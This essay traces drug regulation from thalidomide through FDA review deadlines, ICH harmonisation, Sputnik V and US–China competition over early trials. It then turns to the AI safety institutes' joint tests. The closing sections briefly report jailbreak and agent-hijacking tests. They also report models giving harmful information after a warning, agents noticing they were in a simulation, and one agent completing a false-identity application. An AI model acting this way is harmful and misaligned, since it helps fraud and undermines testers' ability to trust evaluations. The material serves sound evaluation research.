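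In September 1960, the American company Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. Kelsey recalled in *Autobiographical Reflections* that her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. But she and her two fellow reviewers all found problems. The chemist could read German and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, which might explain why large doses did them no harm. Kelsey thought many of the roughly 30 doctors' reports were testimonials rather than scientific studies. She had no particular reason to think the drug was dangerous, but Merrell had not shown that it was safe, so she asked for better studies.

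In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell to find out whether American patients had the same problem. She also asked about pregnancy, because a drug that damaged an adult's nerves after a few months might harm a fetus exposed for as long. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more, though it offered to put a warning on the label. It was still seeking approval when news of the birth defects arrived from Germany, and it withdrew its application in March 1962.

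### How much was luck

Kelsey suspected that Merrell had prepared a poor application because the drug was already selling well in Europe and approval seemed certain. The FDA might have approved a better application before anyone there heard about the nerve damage. Even in September 1961, two months before the drug was withdrawn in Germany, Merrell and its advisers were discussing a label saying nobody knew whether it was safe in pregnancy. If the FDA had accepted that label, some pregnant women would probably still have taken the drug.

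The law mattered as well as luck. Beate Kirk, who wrote a history of the case, credits stricter American legislation and a central agency along with Kelsey's care. In West Germany, companies only had to register a new medicine, according to *History*, an account by the German medicines regulator, BfArM.

But American law hardly controlled drugs that companies were still testing. Merrell gave more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 doctors, who passed them on to nearly 20,000 patients, including several hundred pregnant women. It told many of these doctors that the drug would soon be on sale and that they need not bother much with records. The FDA knew of only 30 or 40 of the doctors until April 1962, when it asked for the full list and began sending inspectors to all of them. The agency linked ten affected births to Merrell's tablets and at least seven to tablets from abroad.

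The American refusal could also have helped scientists find the cause sooner. A German researcher, H. Weicker, suspected thalidomide and asked American medical centres whether they had seen more babies with these defects. Only one had, in Cincinnati, where Merrell had its headquarters. But Grünenthal had given the impression that thalidomide was on the market in the United States, so Weicker ruled it out. If he had known that the FDA had not approved it, the same answers would have supported his suspicion.

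### Stricter laws on both sides of the Atlantic

Congress had been arguing about drug regulation for years when the thalidomide story broke. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist, heard about the defects from a German doctor she had trained, spent about six weeks investigating in Germany, and described her findings to a congressional committee in 1962. The news that Merrell had handed out so many samples added to the alarm. Later that year Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments.

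The amendments required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and required doctors to get patients' consent before giving them an unapproved drug. Under regulations that followed in 1963, companies had to send the FDA their animal results and trial plans before testing a drug on people. They also had to name the doctors involved and report alarming side effects immediately.

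Wardell and Lasagna argue in *Regulation and Drug Development* that these rules would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide. Requiring proof of effectiveness, for instance, would not have stopped it, since thalidomide was a good sedative. The rules on trials did address how Merrell had distributed its samples, although enforcement took time. Kelsey recalled that a few years later another company gave out the drug DMSO just as widely, and the FDA again learned only afterwards which doctors had received it.

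Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963. Companies did not have to submit their drugs, but almost all did. The Medicines Act of 1968 replaced this arrangement with compulsory licensing from 1971. British regulators considered whether a drug worked but left most judgments about how well it worked to doctors. The European Economic Community adopted a directive in January 1965 that banned the sale of any medicine without approval from a member state's authorities. West Germany, which had the most victims, introduced a full licensing system only in 1978.

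None of these governments seems to have tightened its rules to compete with another. Thalidomide had harmed children in Britain and West Germany, and Congress acted after a disaster that happened mostly abroad but had nearly spread to the United States. Taussig's testimony is direct evidence that Congress was learning from a foreign failure rather than trying to match a foreign rule. Many supposed cases of regulatory competition lack such direct evidence.

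### The cost of keeping good drugs out

A regulator can also cause deaths by delaying a useful drug, and these deaths are much harder to see. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell and the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 amendments had created a "drug lag", in which Americans waited years for medicines that people elsewhere already had. Peltzman counted an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients introduced each year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), Wardell looked at new drugs that became available in only one of the two countries between 1962 and 1971, and found nearly four times as many in Britain. Propranolol, a heart drug, reached American doctors three years after British ones, and the FDA took another five years to approve it for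 angina.

Peltzman estimated that 13,000 more Americans would have died if such a delay had held back the first effective tuberculosis drugs by two years. The delay was hypothetical and the drugs were unusually valuable, so the estimate indicates how bad a delay could be, not how many people the 1962 amendments killed.

Britain approved a safer type of sleeping pill, a benzodiazepine, about five years before the United States did. Wardell and Lasagna estimated that at least 3,700 Americans died from accidental sedative poisoning over five years. Judging by how widely New Zealand doctors prescribed the safer drug, about a third of these deaths, or roughly 1,200, were preventable. Even that estimate assumes that companies would have promoted the new drug vigorously and that officials would have endorsed it. An Econlib article repeats the figure of 3,700 without mentioning that only about a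 third of the deaths were preventable.

Merrell had made a very similar argument for thalidomide in April 1961, when it told the FDA that the drug was safer than barbiturates because people could not use it to kill themselves. Kelsey saw some truth in this but did not think it outweighed what nobody yet knew about the drug. A regulator who has to decide early can't tell whether a sleeping pill promoted as safer will turn out like the benzodiazepines or like thalidomide.

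The FDA replied to the critics that caution had kept toxic drugs out of the United States, citing guanoxan, a British blood-pressure drug that could damage the liver. Wardell and Lasagna answered that British doctors rarely used it. By their estimate, patients spent less than 0.25 percent as many days on guanoxan as on a common alternative. They admitted that Britain had suffered some extra harm from new drugs, but judged it small compared with the harm older drugs were already causing. They credited the American rules with much better drug trials and more truthful advertising. They blamed the lag on how officials applied the law rather than on the law itself, and acknowledged that nobody had enough data to measure its total effect.

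*The drug lag*, a later comparison covering 1977 to 1987, found that Britain was still ahead by an average of 1.9 years, and by 3.2 years for heart drugs. Demands for faster approval grew in the following years.

The strict regulator also benefited from the more permissive one. When the FDA warned in 1966 and 1969 that contraceptive pills could cause blood clots, it relied entirely on British and Scandinavian studies. Britain had a better system for tracking side effects after a drug went on sale, and more new drugs to track. A regulator that waits for foreign experience is therefore partly letting foreign patients take the risk, and if every regulator waited, there would be no such experience to learn from. Having separate regulators also made it possible to measure the harm from delaying new drugs. Wardell could not have shown what Americans were missing if British doctors had not already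 been using those drugs.

Foreign evidence helps only if someone acts on it. In the 1960s many young British asthma patients died, apparently after using their inhalers too much. Wardell and Lasagna report that Britain could have saved lives by giving more weight to an Australian warning from three years earlier.

### Would the same protection work for AI?

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that governments consider FDA-style approval for the most advanced AI models. A second regulator could then refuse a model that the first had allowed, as the FDA did with thalidomide. But several conditions that helped in 1961 are missing when a developer lets anyone download a model.

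The FDA made its own decision and did not accept sales in Europe as proof of safety. An AI regulator could be equally independent if it had the legal power to refuse a model and staff who could test it. It would not need to belong to a rival bloc. West Germany was an American ally, and Kelsey learned of the nerve damage from Florence's warning in a British journal. East Germany's refusal of the drug shows that a rival bloc can also catch an error, but less exchange between blocs would make warnings like Florence's harder to find. Information travelled slowly even between friendly countries. Kelsey believed that European labels already warned of nerve damage when Merrell applied, yet the FDA did not find out for months.

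Thalidomide caused a rare and striking defect, yet doctors took four years to identify the cause. Some Germans blamed nuclear tests. Some AI harms, such as fake sexual images, are easy to trace to a particular chatbot. But if a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, investigators may never find out that the attacker used it, or whether the attack would have succeeded without it.

Timing helped the FDA too. When Merrell applied, Europeans had been taking thalidomide for about three years, and another 14 months passed before the drug was withdrawn in Germany. A downloadable model can reach every country on the day of its release, so no regulator can first watch its effects elsewhere. Unlike Kelsey, who had to rely on Merrell's studies, a regulator can run its own tests on the model, but these may miss harms that appear only when millions of people use it.

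The biggest difference is that a national ban gives less protection against a downloadable AI model than against a drug. The FDA kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, and a German patient's tablets could not hurt anyone in the United States. A government can forbid companies to offer a downloadable model, but people can still copy it and may be able to remove its safeguards. Someone in a country that allows the model can also use it to attack a country that bans it. The FDA tried to collect Merrell's tablets, but inspectors could not collect every copy of a model. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is closer to thalidomide, because the developer can block access from one country and can withdraw the model everywhere if another country discovers a serious problem.

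## Drug regulators under common standards and under competition on speed

A second regulator can catch a drug as dangerous as thalidomide, but it can also make companies repeat work. In the 1980s, companies often had to run slightly different versions of the same test to sell a drug in Europe, Japan and the United States. In 1990, regulators and industry associations from all three founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) to write common technical requirements. They promised to remove the duplication without making drugs less safe.

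### Shorter animal tests

The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed disputed that promise in *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*. They argued that regulators and companies had used talk of innovation and scientific progress to justify lower standards of toxicity testing.

One example is the long animal tests that look for slow damage to organs. The United States had expected these to last a year in rodents and in a second species such as dogs, while Europe accepted six months. ICH settled on six months for rodents, citing a scientific consensus, and later on nine months for other animals. The common standard was lower than the American one but, for dogs, higher than the European one. Defenders of the common standard said the second six months rarely revealed anything new in rodents, which companies usually also studied for two years in cancer tests.

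The cancer tests are a harder case for the defenders. A drug may take decades to cause cancer in people, so clinical trials can't detect the risk and regulators rely on animal tests. By the late 1970s, North America, Western Europe and Japan all required tests of 18 to 24 months in both rats and mice. Abraham and Ballinger (2012), in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*, point out that this left ICH no differences to harmonise. Even so, the industry and the European and Japanese regulators wanted to drop the mouse test, arguing that mouse tumours had little bearing on human risk or on decisions about new drugs. The FDA refused, because substances that cause cancer in two species are the most likely to threaten humans.

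In 1997 regulators compromised by letting companies replace the long mouse test with a six-month test on mice genetically engineered to develop tumours faster. Nobody had yet shown that the new test could identify carcinogens reliably, so an industry-funded programme tried it on 21 substances, six of which were known to cause cancer in humans. Of 32 tests on those six, 17 (53 percent) correctly identified the substance as a carcinogen, nine failed to and six were unclear. The tests were much better at clearing harmless substances. All nine members of the programme's steering committee came from industry, and companies most feared a test that raised false alarms about their products.

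The 53 percent figure exaggerates what patients lost. Companies still had to run the two-year rat test, and an American government institute found that combining it with the short mouse test worked better than using the mouse test alone. Many companies also kept the old method, and in 2003 only a quarter of the mouse studies they proposed to the FDA used engineered mice. But the most popular version of the new test was negative for 16 of the 17 drugs submitted to the FDA with it, and most of those 16 had tested positive in rats. From the mid-2000s, American and European regulators recommended 25 animals per group instead of 15.

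Drawing on 53 interviews, Abraham and Ballinger conclude that the industry had captured the regulators, and that the regulators tightened the test only when their reputations were at risk. Regulators and companies describe the same events as learning from experience. Since a tumour in a rat doesn't prove that a drug is dangerous to humans, nobody knows whether the change let any harmful drug through.

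The claim that some long tests add little now has better support. ICH began revising its guideline on cancer tests in 2012. In a study that followed, companies had to predict the result of a two-year rat test from other evidence before the test was finished. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) reports the regulators' assessment of those predictions. Since 2022, ICH has let companies argue that a particular drug does not need the rat test. Predictions made in advance are much more convincing than a validation run by the firms that stood to save money. Common tests for AI models would likewise deserve less trust if developers chose the examples used to validate them.

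### What changed when China joined

China joined ICH in June 2017. Its drug regulator had been slow and short of reviewers, with strict rules for permitting trials and a large backlog, according to *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021*. The government began reforming this system in 2015, so ICH membership was not the original cause of the reform. That year the regulator also told companies to recheck the trial data behind 1,622 applications, and the companies withdrew most of those applications.

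Membership in the ICH committed China to common rules on how to run trials and report unexpected side effects. In other respects China became less demanding. It had often required separate data from Chinese patients, but it began to accept results from international trials, as *Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China* describes. From July 2018 a company could also start a trial if the regulator raised no objection within 60 working days, according to *The China tuberculosis clinical trials consortium network*. Chinese officials say they have adopted every ICH guideline, but adoption does not show how closely hospitals follow them.

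Regulators that shared guidelines could still reach different decisions. In 2022 the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug that its developers had tested only in China. The trial had not compared it with the treatment American patients were getting, and the FDA's advisers had voted 14 to 1 to ask for more evidence. The refusal gave Chinese companies that wanted to sell in the United States a strong reason to run international trials.

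### European agencies that compete for fees

Inside the EU, common rules made it easier for companies to choose between regulators. Since 1995, a company has been able to ask one national agency to assess a drug and then ask the other member states to recognise the result. For the most novel drugs, it applies to the EU's central agency, which gives the assessment to national experts and pays their agencies for the work. Several national agencies depended heavily on fees for such work, and the British one had no other funding.

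In *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000), Abraham and Graham Lewis argued that these agencies competed for business mainly on speed. They interviewed regulators and companies in Britain, Germany and Sweden. A slow agency risked losing applications and the income that paid its staff. This is close to the classic race to the bottom, except that companies could move their applications instead of their factories.

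Other countries could check an agency's assessment, which limited how careless a fast agency could be. A member state that considered an assessment inadequate could object and send the dispute to a European committee. At first, though, companies could avoid the committee by withdrawing their application from the country that objected. Abraham and Lewis showed that agencies felt pressure to hurry but did not measure whether the faster agencies approved more harmful drugs.

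### Approvals just before a deadline

American data allow a more direct test of how time pressure affects drug reviews. After years of complaints about the drug lag, Congress passed a law in 1992 that made companies pay fees for the review of their drugs. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and in return promised to decide on most applications by a deadline, which is now six months for drugs that offer a major improvement and ten months for others. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

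In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked at drugs with new active ingredients. They compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time, checking for severe problems after approval, such as a withdrawal for safety reasons or a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label. About 14 percent of the drugs approved just before a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3 percent of the others.

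The FDA replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the agency had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that, in the corrected figures, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Those percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections can change the result noticeably.

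Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 and found that approvals did pile up before deadlines. A high-priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Compared with other drugs, those approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

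The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then challenged this version as well, in *Time Enough for Safety*. They corrected what they considered clear errors in the data and added other possible causes of safety problems. The relationship was no longer statistically significant, and it changed with the method of analysis. The researchers who had found the pattern and the economists whose agency it reflected badly on both had a stake in the result, so the question remains open.

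Even if Carpenter and colleagues are right, their result does not show that fast reviews are dangerous, because drugs approved well ahead of a deadline were in the safer comparison group. The researchers suspected that deadlines cut short the final discussions, in which reviewers settle the label and decide how to manage known risks. A regulator can avoid this by hiring more reviewers, which the fees also made possible. The staff of the FDA's drug centre more than doubled between 1981 and 2005.

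### Russia registers a vaccine before its main trial

On 11 August 2020 Russia became the first country to register a COVID-19 vaccine for civilian use. It named the vaccine Sputnik V, after the satellite the Soviet Union put into orbit in 1957, before the United States had launched one. The vaccine's developer, the Gamaleya institute in Moscow, had tested it on only 76 volunteers and had not begun the large trial needed to show whether it worked. Russia was first because it approved the vaccine before most of the evidence existed, not simply because it reviewed evidence faster.

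The vaccine turned out to work well. In February 2021 *The Lancet* published interim results from the large trial. From three weeks after the first dose, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people and 62 of 4,902 people who had received a placebo fell ill with COVID-19. The vaccine's efficacy is the share of cases it prevented:

1 − (16/14,964) ÷ (62/4,902) ≈ 0.915, or about 92 percent.

Outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published numbers, and the developers did not release the raw data. But Hungary, which used the vaccine widely, later found that it prevented about 86 percent of infections and nearly all deaths. Russia had still taken a risk, because its regulator could not have known in August 2020 that the vaccine would work.

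Foreign regulators also had to know whether each batch matched the vaccine in the trial. Sputnik V uses two cold viruses, altered so that they can't multiply, to carry genetic material into cells. In April 2021 the Brazilian regulator, Anvisa, refused to allow imports. It had concluded from the manufacturer's documents, without testing any doses itself, that some doses might contain viruses that could still multiply. The Russian side denied the problem and threatened to sue. In June, Anvisa allowed limited imports under strict conditions.

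The European Medicines Agency began reviewing Sputnik V in March 2021 and never approved it. The World Health Organization suspended its review later that year after its inspectors found problems at a Russian factory. About 70 countries authorised the vaccine despite its weak start, but the regulators that asked for the most evidence did not. It also struggled to win trust in Russia. In a Levada Center poll in early 2021, 62 percent of Russians did not want it, although many of them may have distrusted any new vaccine.

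Western companies and regulators responded to pressure for speed with promises that would be embarrassing to break. On 8 September 2020 the heads of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, pledged to seek approval only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, had already promised to resign if the agency authorized an unproven vaccine. In October the FDA told companies that it expected safety data covering at least two months after the last dose for at least half of the participants.

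Russia's registration of Sputnik V gave Western companies an example to distance themselves from, but American politics gave them a more pressing reason for the pledge. President Trump was suggesting that a vaccine could be ready by the election on 3 November, and many Americans feared that politicians would force an early approval. The pledge is good evidence that companies compete to be trusted when customers are nervous, but much weaker evidence that a rival bloc made them do it.

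Western regulators still competed on speed. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, the United States on 11 December and the EU on 21 December, and a British minister boasted about coming first. But all three relied on the same trial of about 43,000 people and differed mainly in how they reviewed it.

### The contest over early trials

The United States and China are competing to host Phase 1 trials, the first tests of new drugs in people. China's share of these trials passed the American share in 2021, according to *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan by the US health department (HHS), which oversees the FDA. Investors often follow the first human data, so a country that hosts the early trials may also attract later research and factories.

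China has shortened its reviews in stages. Under the 60-day rule, the average review time fell to about 50 working days. In 2025, after a pilot, the regulator added a 30-working-day route for some innovative drugs, according to CCFDIE's *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025). A company using this route must promise to enrol its first Chinese participant within 12 weeks. The draft rules also required the company to arrange the hospital's approval and the ethics review before applying, according to Covington's *China proposes to expand 30-day review pathway for innovative drug trials* (2025).

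These reviews are no faster than the American ones. Thirty working days is about six weeks, whereas an American trial can go ahead 30 calendar days after the company applies, unless the FDA objects. HHS calls the two review periods comparable and attributes most of the American delay to other steps. On average, companies submit an application 380 days after requesting a preliminary meeting with the FDA. After the FDA's review, ethics committees and contract negotiations can add up to 13 months.

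The whole process seems to be faster in China. Karim Mikhail, a senior FDA official, wrote in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that a Phase 1 trial can take up to two years in the United States and takes nine months in China. But in 2023 only 56 percent of Chinese trials began recruiting within six months, according to *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China*. China also lets doctors start some trials of cell and gene therapies without the usual application to the drug regulator. HHS acknowledges that this flexibility somewhat weakens oversight and quality control.

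American officials have been open about their motive. *HHS, responding to China’s rise, moves to fast-track early drug research* (Gardner, 2026) describes the plan HHS announced in June 2026 as including reforms meant to attract early trials that would otherwise go overseas. Mikhail wrote that the president and the health secretary had told the FDA to use every tool it had to reverse the trend. Such statements are much better evidence of rivalry than timing alone. But the plan also includes older changes that officials had first defended on other grounds.

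| American change | Faster process or less evidence? | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts help companies prepare trial applications (pilot, September 2026) | Faster process | Chinese competition |
| Clearer list of the manufacturing data needed for a first trial (2026) | Less than many companies send, but generally no less than the FDA already wanted | Foreign competition |
| One ethics committee for a trial at several hospitals (under consideration) | Faster process | Duplicate reviews, as part of the plan to compete |
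| Fewer animal tests for some drugs (draft rules from December 2025) | Less animal evidence | At first better methods, lower costs and animal welfare; later also foreign competition |
| One main trial before approval instead of two (February 2026) | Less evidence in many cases | Better science; later included in the plan to compete |

According to Wu (2026), in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, the pilot began in September. It mostly changes who does the preparatory work. Hospitals, universities and other approved institutions will advise companies and assess parts of their applications. The FDA will review these parts as they arrive and will still make the decision. The approved institutions may include contract research organisations, which earn their money by running trials for drug companies, so the FDA would have to make sure that they don't assess future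 customers too leniently. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, questioned whether the plan would be enough for the United States to catch up.

Fewer animal tests provide less evidence, but may not always reduce safety. In 2006 a London trial gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in monkeys. All six suffered organ failure. Another monkey study would probably not have helped them, but a test on the right human cells might have. The draft rules could improve safety if better tests replace the old ones, but weaken it if companies simply test less.

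The move to a single main trial has little to do with early research, but it changes the evidence for approval the most. For decades the FDA normally wanted two convincing trials before approving a drug, although a 1997 law allowed it to accept one with supporting evidence. In February 2026 it made one trial the usual requirement, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials*. If a drug that does nothing has a 1 in 40 chance of passing each trial by luck, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. The better the supporting evidence, such as data on how the drug acts in the body, the more it narrows this gap. The FDA could also close the gap by demanding a stronger result from the single trial.

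Countries in the same bloc can compete over trials too. HHS also wants to match Australia, an American ally, where a trial can begin within 70 days of the final plan. Competition with China adds a security motive, since HHS cites a warning that the United States could lose military and economic advantages if it falls behind in biotechnology. The pressure is likely to continue. China's new five-year plan for its drug industry aims to make the industry much more competitive by 2030, according to Owens and Bettelheim (2026), in *HHS seeks to speed up clinical trials*.

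A badly prepared early trial mainly endangers its volunteers, so a country that relaxes its rules for early trials mostly puts people within its own borders at risk. The standard for final approval also affects drug development abroad. HHS estimates that global companies spent more than $137 billion on licences for Chinese drugs in 2025, and many of those drugs will need FDA approval to earn the money back. As long as the American market stays open to them, the FDA can require good trials from Chinese developers, as it did with sintilimab. If the FDA asks for less evidence in order to compete with China, Chinese developers will need less evidence too.

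## The network of AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

AI safety institutes test advanced AI models and develop test methods. Unlike drug regulators, most of them cannot demand evidence from a company or keep its product off the market. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. China attended and signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI. A year later, institutes from nine countries and the EU formed an international network (the Network) without China.

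### What an institute can and cannot do

The British institute, UK AISI, tests frontier models, which are the most capable available at the time or close to it. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Its staff might test, for example, whether a model makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. They also study safety cases, which are developers' structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

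Institutes depend on developers for some of this work. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, but only the developer can let outsiders test a model before its release. In autumn 2024 Anthropic gave the British and American institutes early access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran "separate but complementary tests" of its biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Neither institute could have stopped the release, whatever the results. The EU's AI Office, also a member of the Network, is an exception among the institutes because it enforces part of the AI Act. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether cooperation between developers and the British and American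 institutes would last, since Britain seemed to be moving away from compulsory testing and the American institute's future was in doubt.

Tests also have limits that legal powers would not remove. If testers can't get a model to do something dangerous, the model may be unable to do it, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way.

### Ten members and China's counterpart

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has no Latin American members, and it does not include India, which announced its own institute in January 2025. China is not a member either, and its absence matters most because its developers compete with the leading American ones.

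China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. After the Bletchley summit, a group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted a body that could talk to the new foreign institutes. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris.

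CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, which spared the government from choosing one over the others. Canada, France and India had organised their institutes in a similar way. CnAISDA's address is at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Andrew Yao, one of its leading figures, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "we are going to be eliminated" if people did nothing about AI.

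In mid-2025, CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and also advised the government. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but the exact relationship was unclear. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not seem equipped to test models itself. Some of its members ran tests, ranging from checks for content that might harm China's national image to checks on whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals.

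Foreign institutes clearly influenced CnAISDA, whose founders presented it as China's version of an AI safety institute. But the founders copied only the role of representing the country abroad and left out independent testing of Chinese developers. Chinese lawmakers had been similarly selective with the GDPR, copying its rules for companies but few of its limits on the state.

CnAISDA's role includes talking to other countries' institutes, but it has not joined the Network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted CnAISDA's launch as a bid for "a seat at the table". In July 2026 the Network still had the same ten members, and no Chinese institution appears in the reports on its joint tests. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai that month, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with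 29 founding nations* (2026). Its 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia. None of these four countries belongs to the Network.

### Three joint tests

The Network had completed three joint testing exercises by July 2025, each aimed mainly at improving test methods rather than judging particular models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise published by October 2026.

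| Exercise | Models | Subject | Institutes that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, performance in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, Australia, United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | Unnamed | Agents that handle fraud, private data and hacking tasks | Singapore, United Kingdom, Australia, France, South Korea, EU |

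The first exercise showed that careful testers can get different results from the same test. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the same model the same school maths problems, after showing it eight worked examples. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the model scored 96.4 percent in the American test but 89.9 percent in Singapore's. The institutes compared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent. If a law had required 95 percent, the model would at first have passed the American test and failed Singapore's because of differences in the testing software.

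Scores on a reading test ranged even more widely, from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, but this time nobody had made a mistake. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their instructions, while the British had asked plainly. The American score therefore measured what the model could do with help, and the British score what it did without much.

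These results only partly support having several regulators. The extra testers were useful because Singapore's institute might never have noticed its problem if it had worked alone. But the testers found the cause only because they shared their code and logs with each other, which rival blocs may be reluctant to do.

### Safeguards in ten languages

In the first exercise, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The second exercise examined whether safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, also weaken outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for ten languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property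 and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. Singapore ran all the tests. Japan repeated some on its own systems in Japanese, and Australia did the same in Mandarin.

Human reviewers judged about 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. The published results do not identify which model got which score. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, though on privacy they did worse in English than in others. They were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of the attempts acceptably.

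The institutes also had a third model grade the answers, because human review is slow. Its grades differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. Most often, the tested model had begun with a warning but then given the harmful information, and the grading model had passed the answer because of the warning.

Some disagreements came from local law. The Canadian institute reviewed the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt was not a valid test there, however well it was translated. Countries that share a test method may therefore still need their own questions.

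### Agents that commit fraud and leak data

An AI agent can use tools such as email or a bank account, so it can do harm as well as describe it. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third exercise, which tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. Others tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in data the agent reads so that it acts for the attacker. A third group of tasks was innocent but risky, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contained a password.

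One model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent. In the second exercise, which covered only conversations, even the lowest-scoring category did better than the best language here. But the agents' low scores partly reflect incorrect tool use, which could count as a failure even on an innocent task. About 30 percent of the innocent tasks in English went wrong in execution. Small differences between languages also mean little, because with 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46 percent, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

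AI judges did worse than before. Depending on the language, one disagreed with humans on 15 to 36 percent of the tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. When they disagreed, the AI judges were usually too lenient. In one case they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The agents sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation. One filled in an application for a social security number under a false identity, while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Testers can't tell from such a case whether the agent would have refused in real life.

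The cybersecurity part produced more practical advice. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time. The choice of challenge set affected the results far more than any setting. One model reached its text limit in 81 percent of its failed attempts at the harder set, but doubling the limit hardly helped. Ten attempts at each challenge gave little more certainty than five, so later testers may be able to halve their costs by running only five.

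### Who controlled the tests

The United States led the first exercise with Britain and Singapore, only commented on the cybersecurity analysis in the second, and took no part in the third. Even so, the other institutes ran the third exercise's harder set of hacking challenges on software from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute.

Adan and colleagues examined who did what in all three exercises. Britain and Singapore led and ran models each time. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. The published records mention no model runs by Kenya or Canada in any exercise, though they may be incomplete. In the third exercise, the AI judges disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyan reviewers were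 well placed to spot errors in a scoring system they did not control.

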